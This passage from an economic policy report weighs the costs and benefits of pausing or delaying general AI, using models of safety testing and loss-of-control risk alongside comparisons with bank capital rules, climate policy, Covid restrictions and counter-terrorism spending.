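The case for hurrying depends on that burst of progress, which nobody has observed. It also assumes that developers can safely hold a finished system while they study it, and that companies and governments will be willing to wait once they have something so valuable.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner doesn't know the starting risk and treats seven values, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk at launch rises by 1.5 percentage points. The planner is better off in both because it can launch early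 if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which a delay with a fixed end date doesn't allow.

### When a pause makes the danger worse

Gan separates two kinds of danger. One comes from having a powerful model in use, and it adds up month by month. The other comes from moving to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than on how long the advance takes. A pause stops the second danger but not the first. Gan's test for another month is therefore:

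**value of a month = safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of standing still**

Gan applies this to the 18-month period of development described earlier, which has a 75% chance of losing control at full speed. If the lab keeps its usual share of computing power in safety research and later resumes the same path, the first month of a pause at the start lowers that chance by about three percentage points. A month's pause lowers the risk less as development proceeds, and after month 15.9 it raises the risk. By then the current model is already very dangerous, and little of the remaining danger comes from further development.

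Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points. Computing power grows during the pause, so the lab passes through the most dangerous stages faster when it restarts. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the danger of waiting outweighs this benefit and the total risk rises. Rules that slow the lab by capping its capability research raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab spends longer at every stage.

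Catching up quickly after a pause reduces risk only if later models are much more dangerous to have in use than early ones. If all models were equally dangerous, a pause without useful research would always raise the risk. Gan also assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly danger of moving to stronger models. If the danger more than doubled, a rapid restart could cancel the benefit or even raise the risk.

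Gan and Bostrom seem to disagree about when to pause. Near the end of Gan's full-speed path, keeping the current model in use for one more month would carry about a 45% chance of catastrophe (an original calculation from Gan's figures). Bostrom wants developers to stop and run tests at about that point, but his planner does so before deploying the system, whereas Gan's figure is for a model already in use. Which of them is closer to the truth depends on whether a lab can contain a finished system while studying it.

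Gan also considers the possibility that stronger models make safety research more productive. If productivity triples and half of early safety knowledge becomes useless over the 18 months, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. Pausing at once is only slightly worse, lowering it by 44.8 points.

### The rate of safety progress

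The rates of safety progress in all these models are hypothetical. Houlden and Bostrom chose a range of values to see what would follow, and Gan derived a rate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that safety rules could cut a 75% risk to about 40%. The rate of a tenth a year in the example above is also an assumption. The next table varies only that rate, keeping the 10% starting risk and the fixed loss of 0.5 percentage points a year.

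| Yearly fall in remaining risk | Years worth waiting | Risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 10% |
| 7% | 5 | 7.0% |
| 10% | 7 | 4.8% |
| 20% | 7 | 2.1% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.6% |

With these losses from delay, no constant rate of risk reduction justifies an eighth year. That year can remove at most 0.49 percentage points of risk, which happens at a rate of 12.5% a year. A longer delay would be justified only by a higher starting risk, a smaller yearly loss or progress that speeds up later.

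No government could apply the test with the precision of the tables. In the main example, the falls in years seven and eight differ by only 0.05 points, far less than the disagreement over the total risk. But the exact stopping year matters little, since waiting ten years instead of seven loses only 0.2 points. It matters more whether safety research is making AI at least 5% less risky each year, because below that rate the delay in this example isn't worth starting.

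## How other fields have traded growth for safety

Bank regulators have already done a calculation much like the one for delaying general AI. Their rules make the economy slightly smaller every year but make financial crises rarer. Governments have accepted similar trade-offs to limit climate change, Covid-19 and terrorism. For each, we can calculate how much the danger had to fall to make up for the lost output, then look at what people learned afterwards. The break-even figures below are our own calculations unless we name a source.

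### Bank capital

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with shareholders' money, called capital. When borrowers default, shareholders take the losses first, so a bank with more capital can survive more defaults. But shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a bank with more capital charges more for loans, companies invest less, and output falls a little.

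After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, compared the damage from banking crises with the output lost by requiring banks to hold more capital. Its report, *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), found that a typical country had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years. The median estimate of the total damage from a crisis was 63% of one year's GDP. The figure was 19% in studies that assumed a full recovery and 158% in studies that allowed for permanent damage. Each extra percentage point of capital, measured against a bank's risk-weighted assets, lowered annual output by 0.09%.

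Raising capital from 7% to 10% would therefore reduce output by 0.27% a year. If a crisis costs 63% of GDP, the rule breaks even when the yearly chance of a crisis falls by 0.27 ÷ 63, or 0.43 percentage points. The committee's models predicted a fall from 4.6% to 1.4%, or 3.2 points, which is more than seven times the break-even amount. At the lowest crisis cost, breaking even would take a fall of 1.4 points, which is still less than the models predicted.

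Regulators can use the same figures to decide where to stop raising capital requirements. Raising capital from 7% to 8% lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 1.6 percentage points, but raising it from 13% to 14% lowers that chance by only 0.1 points.

| Cost of a crisis, share of one year's GDP | Fall needed for each extra point of capital | Capital level at which to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.47 points a year | 10% |
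| 63% | 0.14 | 13% |
| 158% | 0.06 | Above 15% |

This is the yearly test for a delay, with points of capital in place of years.

*The costs and benefits of bank capital* (2019), a Basel Committee working paper, compares the 2010 assessment with eight later studies and concludes that the best level of capital is probably similar to the original estimate or higher. The estimates behind that conclusion vary widely, though. One later count puts the frequency of crises at 2.6% a year instead of 4 to 5%. Estimates of how much an extra point of capital lowers the yearly chance of a crisis differ more than fiftyfold, from 0.03 to 1.7 percentage points.

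The lowest of those estimates, from the Bank of England, is well below the 0.14 points in the table. The Bank's researchers still recommended capital of 10 to 14%, because they thought an extra point of capital would lower output by at most 0.05% a year.

The 2010 assessment may also have been right for partly the wrong reason. It assumed that capital prevents crises but does nothing to make them milder. Jordà and colleagues, whose work the 2019 review describes, studied 17 countries from 1870 to 2013. They found that banks' capital levels hardly helped to predict a crisis, but that countries whose banks held more capital lost much less output when a crisis came.

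The Basel Committee (2022) reported that the reforms had made banks more resilient, and it found no considerable evidence of the feared harm to lending or to banks' cost of capital. American regulators are still adjusting their version. In March 2026 they withdrew a disputed 2023 proposal and issued new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The Federal Reserve expects to finalise its capital rules this month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

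### A plan to end bailouts

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis wanted to go much further. Its 2016 proposal, *The Minneapolis Plan to End Too Big to Fail*, would require the largest American banks to hold 23.5% capital. Any bank that the Treasury Secretary still considered a danger to the whole financial system would have to keep adding capital until it reached 38%. The plan gives the chance of a bailout over 100 years, and the third column shows the equivalent yearly chance.

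| Rules | Chance of a bailout in 100 years | Chance per year | Total cost, share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2007 | 84% | 1.8% | 0% |
| As in 2016 | 67% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 23.5% capital | 39% | 0.49% | 24% |
| 38% capital | 9% | 0.09% | 41% |

Going from the 2016 rules to 38% capital only just breaks even at the plan's discount rate of 5% a year. At that rate, the total added cost of 30% of GDP is like losing 1.5% of GDP every year. The plan puts the cost of a crisis at 158% of GDP, so the yearly chance of a crisis must fall by 0.95 percentage points to offset that loss, and it falls by 1.01. Over 100 years, the chance of a bailout falls by 58 points, which without discounting would imply a benefit of 92% of GDP, three times the added cost. That overstates the benefit because many of the prevented crises would be decades away.

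The first part of the plan more than breaks even, but the second part does not. Raising capital to 23.5% must cut the annual chance of a crisis by 0.41 percentage points to break even, and it cuts it by 0.61. Going from 23.5% to 38% must cut it by a further 0.54 points, but cuts it by only 0.40. The Minneapolis Fed wrote that 23.5% nearly maximises the net benefit, and that it chose 38% to bring the 100-year chance of a crisis below 10% while keeping total costs below total benefits. A government would be making the same choice if it waited ten years for safer AI because the total benefits still exceeded the total costs, even though waiting seven years would have a larger net benefit.

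The higher requirement was also meant to encourage large banks to split up. Neel Kashkari, the Minneapolis Fed's president, expected it to reduce profits so much that several would choose to do so, as MPR News' *Minneapolis Fed proposes motivating big banks to split up* (2018) reports. If all the large banks did, none would need to hold 38% capital, and the 9% figure would no longer apply. In its final plan, the Minneapolis Fed says the chance of a bailout would then probably be below 39%, but that it cannot calculate a figure. Regulators never adopted the plan.

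### Climate change and rare disasters

Cutting emissions would reduce output more than either banking reform, and economists disagree about how much of the benefit comes from avoiding a catastrophe. In its 2022 report on mitigation, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) compared keeping warming below 2°C with continuing the policies of 2020. The cuts would leave world GDP 1.3 to 2.7% lower in 2050, before counting the benefits of less warming. Yearly growth would be 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points slower, and the world economy would still at least double between 2020 and 2050. That slowdown is slightly smaller than the lowest of the four AI growth boosts, 0.1 percentage points.

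Most studies of climate policy weigh this cost against fairly predictable damage, such as lower crop yields and flooded coasts. The economist Martin Weitzman thought they should focus instead on the small chance of catastrophic warming. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he suggested roughly a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C, which are temperatures nobody has experienced. He also proved what he called a dismal theorem, which states that if the chance of extreme warming shrinks slowly enough as the temperature rises, and people are averse enough to risk, the expected loss is infinite and outweighs everything else in the calculation.

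A simpler calculation shows where the infinity comes from. Suppose emission cuts make everyone permanently 2% poorer, and their only benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that would permanently reduce consumption. The table shows how much the probability of that disaster must fall for the cuts to break even.

| Consumption after the disaster | Logarithmic utility | Curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
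| Half of today's | 2.9 points | 2.0 points |
| A tenth | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| A hundredth | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Human extinction, with a life-year worth 6 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

With a curvature of 2, the required reduction in risk approaches zero as the survivors get poorer, so society should give up almost anything to remove a tiny chance of near-total ruin. Oddly, a world with a hundredth of today's consumption counts in the table as more than sixteen times as bad as extinction, because this utility function makes life worse than death below about a seventh of today's average consumption. Limiting the loss, for example to the value of survival, stops it from becoming infinite. Weitzman knew this, and replied that the answer then depends on where the limit is set, which no one knows how to measure.

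William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that people do not behave as if they would pay without limit to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. The break-even calculations for AI are consistent with his position in that they give extinction a large but finite value, so removing a small enough risk is never worth a large sacrifice.

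Estimates of both the costs and the benefits of cutting emissions have since changed. The IPCC reported that the unit costs of solar power and lithium-ion batteries fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2019, which makes emission cuts cheaper than earlier studies expected. In 2021 it narrowed its very likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide to 2–5°C, which makes Weitzman's most extreme temperatures look less likely but doesn't rule them out. Scientists narrowed the range partly by studying past climates, and general AI has no similar record to study.

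### Pandemic closures

Covid-19 is the closest of the four cases to the AI calculation, because the main loss was lives rather than income. In *Trading Off Consumption and Covid-19 Deaths* (2020), Hall, Jones and Klenow asked how much people would give up to avoid all the pandemic's deaths. Based on an early estimate that it would kill 0.44% of the population, their answer was 28% of a year's GDP, as Jones recounts.

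We can reproduce that figure with inputs familiar from the AI calculation. Suppose the people who died would otherwise have lived another 14.5 years on average, with each year worth six years of consumption. Avoiding a 0.44% chance of death is then worth 0.0044 × 14.5 × 6, or 38% of a year's consumption, if we value money as people do at their current level of consumption. But each further cut in consumption within the year would hurt more than the last, and with a curvature of 2 this lowers the amount to 28%.

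The United States actually lost nearly 4% of GDP, and by Jones's count, 1.3 million Americans still died of Covid. The 28% would have been in exchange for preventing every Covid death, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that Americans did seven times too little.

On the same assumptions, the response was worth giving up 4% of a year's consumption if it lowered the death rate by at least 0.05 percentage points or so, which means saving roughly 160,000 American lives. That is about a ninth of the deaths in the early forecast. This calculation leaves out other losses, such as missed schooling. Jones says there is little sense that 4% was the best amount to give up.

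Gilson attributes the 4% loss of GDP to lockdowns and other public health measures, but Jones's paper describes people limiting their own activity. Later evidence favours Jones's account. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), Goolsbee and Syverson used mobile phone data to compare businesses on either side of local borders where the rules differed. Visits to businesses fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that fall. If GDP followed the same pattern, the restrictions reduced it by about 0.5% and needed to save only about 18,000 lives to justify the loss.

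Similarly, if a frightening accident would have made AI developers and customers hold back anyway, the growth lost for that reason isn't a cost of the delay policy.

The estimated death rate also changed. Jones now puts it at around 0.3%, which lowers the amount worth paying to avoid the pandemic from 28% of a year's GDP to about 21%. Epidemiologists could correct the estimate within a few years because they could count deaths.

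### Counter-terrorism

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart calculated how many attacks American security spending would have to prevent to justify its cost, rather than estimating how many it had prevented.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, yearly spending on homeland security rose by about $75 billion, or around 0.5% of GDP. Mueller and Stewart considered an attack like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010. They assumed that it would have done $100 million of damage and that the new measures removed 45% of the risk. Each such attack would then justify $45 million of spending, so the $75 billion would break even only if 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, would have succeeded without the extra security.

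Even without a good model of terrorism, it is clear that this is far too many. The answer is less clear for very large attacks. If an attack did $200 billion of damage, roughly the scale of September 11, the spending would break even with about five attempts every six years, which still seems high to most people.

No terrorist attack on the scale of September 11 has happened in the United States since. This doesn't prove that counterterrorism spending worked, because we would expect the same result if the threat had been small to begin with. A delay to general AI could leave the same doubt. If humanity survived, supporters would credit the delay and critics would say the danger had never been real.

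### Jones's step from Covid to AI

Jones begins by comparing AI with the Covid pandemic. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous as Covid was, so spending a comparable share of GDP on AI safety could make sense. The comparison understates the case in one way, because Covid mostly killed old people. Extinction would kill everyone, and the average person has nearly three times as many years left as the Covid victims in the calculation above.

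The value of a life gives a larger figure of $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1% risk of death, as calculated earlier. People should pay no more than that, and should pay the full amount only if it would remove the whole risk.

Jones's model accounts for how much of the risk the money would remove, which is at most half in the central case described earlier. If the risk in that case is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% of GDP a year to 8.3%. If people care about one future generation as large as today's population, it rises to 29.5%. Across Jones's simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% about two-thirds of the time. Gilson notes that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

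These amounts look too high by Jones's own estimates. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 0.6 years of GDP, after allowing for the ten years before the danger arrives. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, but it removes only two-thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP.

The equation for the best amount of spending has inconsistent units. It counts ten years of spending towards reducing the risk, but only one year of lost consumption. The next table shows solutions to Jones's equation as written in the March 2025 draft, and with all ten years of lost consumption counted. In the last two rows, the figures in both columns are this report's own calculations.

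| Case | Best spending as written, share of GDP a year | With all ten years of lost consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk (central case) | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 5% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so 15.8% is the right amount to spend for a 10% risk. Under Jones's central assumptions about effectiveness, no spending is worthwhile until the risk exceeds about 2.4%, and the best amount reaches 1% of GDP at a risk of about 2.6%. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% would still justify spending far more than anyone spends today, while the superforecasters' 0.38% would do so only if safety research works much better than Jones assumes or if future generations count.

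The best amount to spend is zero in a third of Jones's simulations, and it doesn't take extreme inputs to get that result. The draft's equation gives zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if spending could remove only a tenth of a 1% risk. By a rough calculation, including all the years of lost consumption raises the share of runs with no spending to more than four-fifths, partly because the simulations never consider a risk above 2%. When Jones allows risks of up to 10%, the equation as written gives average spending of 20.7% of GDP and zero in about an eighth of the runs, but those figures also need to be corrected to include all the years of lost consumption.

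### Buying research and giving up growth

Even a correct figure for safety spending would not show how long to delay general AI, because the two policies reduce consumption in different ways. Jones assumes that general AI arrives on schedule and that the economy gets all the growth it brings. People consume less while they pay for research, and once the payments stop, their consumption returns to where it would have been. A narrow-only policy requires no direct payments, but it slows economic growth, and in the reference case people stay poorer for the rest of their lives.

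The size of the growth boost matters much more for a delay than for research spending. Spending 1% of GDP on research for ten years loses a tenth of a year's consumption at today's level, or somewhat more if the economy is growing. A ten-year delay loses 1.75 years of consumption if general AI would add one percentage point to growth, and 14 years if it would add eight.

Spending and delay also reduce risk in different ways. Money can pay for more researchers and computing power, but some work, such as training people or watching how a system behaves over several years, takes time regardless of funding. A delay provides that time but doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it well. Jones measures effectiveness as the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. An analyst can't apply this measure to a delay, because it doesn't cover how much risk a year of waiting would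 eliminate.

A society can both delay AI and fund safety research, so it should start with whichever removes risk more cheaply. Suppose the risk is 10%, half of it is removable, and Jones's central estimate of effectiveness is right. Spending 1% of GDP on research for ten years would then lower the risk by about a third of a percentage point. If AI would raise growth by one percentage point, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by nearly six points to match the research's loss of consumption per point removed. The delay would break even at only 0.60 points, but if it removed one or two points, it would still be a much more expensive way to reduce risk than the first few hundred billion dollars of research.

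Delay can still be a good policy, because each further 1% of GDP spent on research removes less risk than the one before. But the case for a delay should count only the risk it removes beyond what affordable research would have removed anyway. Delay and research may also help each other, since ten years of waiting with hardly any safety research would probably achieve little.

Some policies would both fund safety research and slow AI down. Jones, for example, raises the idea of taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spending the money on safety research. The tax would slow AI down slightly by making it more expensive.

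### How the AI decision differs

The next table puts the earlier cases beside the reference case for a ten-year AI delay, before the factor (1 − p).

| Policy | Output given up | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Bank capital raised from 7% to 10% | 0.27% a year | 0.43 points off the yearly chance of a crisis |
| Emission cuts, if they only prevented extinction | About 2%, lasting | 0.34 points |
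| US response to Covid | About 4%, for one year | 0.05 points off the death rate |
| US counter-terrorism | About 0.5% a year | 1,667 small attacks a year |
| AI delay, one-point boost | 5% after ten years, lasting | 0.67 points |
| AI delay, eight-point boost | 33% after ten years, lasting | 4.6 points |

With a one-point boost, delaying AI resembles decisions that governments already make. The lasting loss of income is about twice the upper end of the IPCC's range for 2050. The last row shows a loss of a third of everyone's income for decades, and no government has knowingly accepted anything like that to reduce a risk. The closest comparison might be a major war, but the danger in a war is usually visible.

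The Basel Committee could measure everything in GDP because a banking crisis and a capital rule both change income by modest amounts. An AI catastrophe would cause too large a loss for that method. Using it would repeat the error described near the start and raise the break-even reduction for an eight-point boost from 4.6 points to 48.

Most of the losses in the other cases were recoverable, at least for society as a whole. By the Basel Committee's median estimate, a banking crisis reduces output by about two-thirds of a year's worth. In the reference case, an average person would lose 240 years of consumption to extinction, about 380 times as much. Preventing one percentage point of extinction risk is therefore worth as much as preventing nearly four otherwise certain banking crises. So a sacrifice of growth that would be absurd as a banking rule can still be reasonable for AI.

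Recovery also gives regulators a chance to correct their mistakes. If bank capital requirements are too low, regulators will eventually learn this from a crisis and can change the rules before the next one. If the requirements are too high, regulators can lower them, and the country has lost a fraction of a percent of output for a few years. A government that launches a dangerous general AI too early may not get another attempt. Delaying too long is easier to correct, although the correction would come too late for people who die waiting for a cure.

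The biggest difference between setting bank capital rules and deciding whether to delay general AI is the evidence available. The Basel Committee had lists of 24 to 34 banking crises in its members' countries since 1985. It knew roughly how often crises happened, how much they cost and how much capital banks had held beforehand. AI has never caused an extinction, so no one can count how often general AI leads to one, or compare countries that delayed it with countries that did not.

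Even with dozens of crises to study, researchers' estimates of how much an extra point of capital helps still differ more than fiftyfold. Estimates of how much a ten-year delay would reduce AI risk are unlikely to be more precise. The case for more bank capital held up despite this disagreement because the expected fall in risk was more than seven times the break-even. An AI delay will rarely have such a wide margin. If AI raises growth by one percentage point and carries a 5% risk, a delay would have to remove about 4.7 of the five percentage points of risk to match that margin. With a 20% risk, it would have to remove about four points, or a fifth of the danger.
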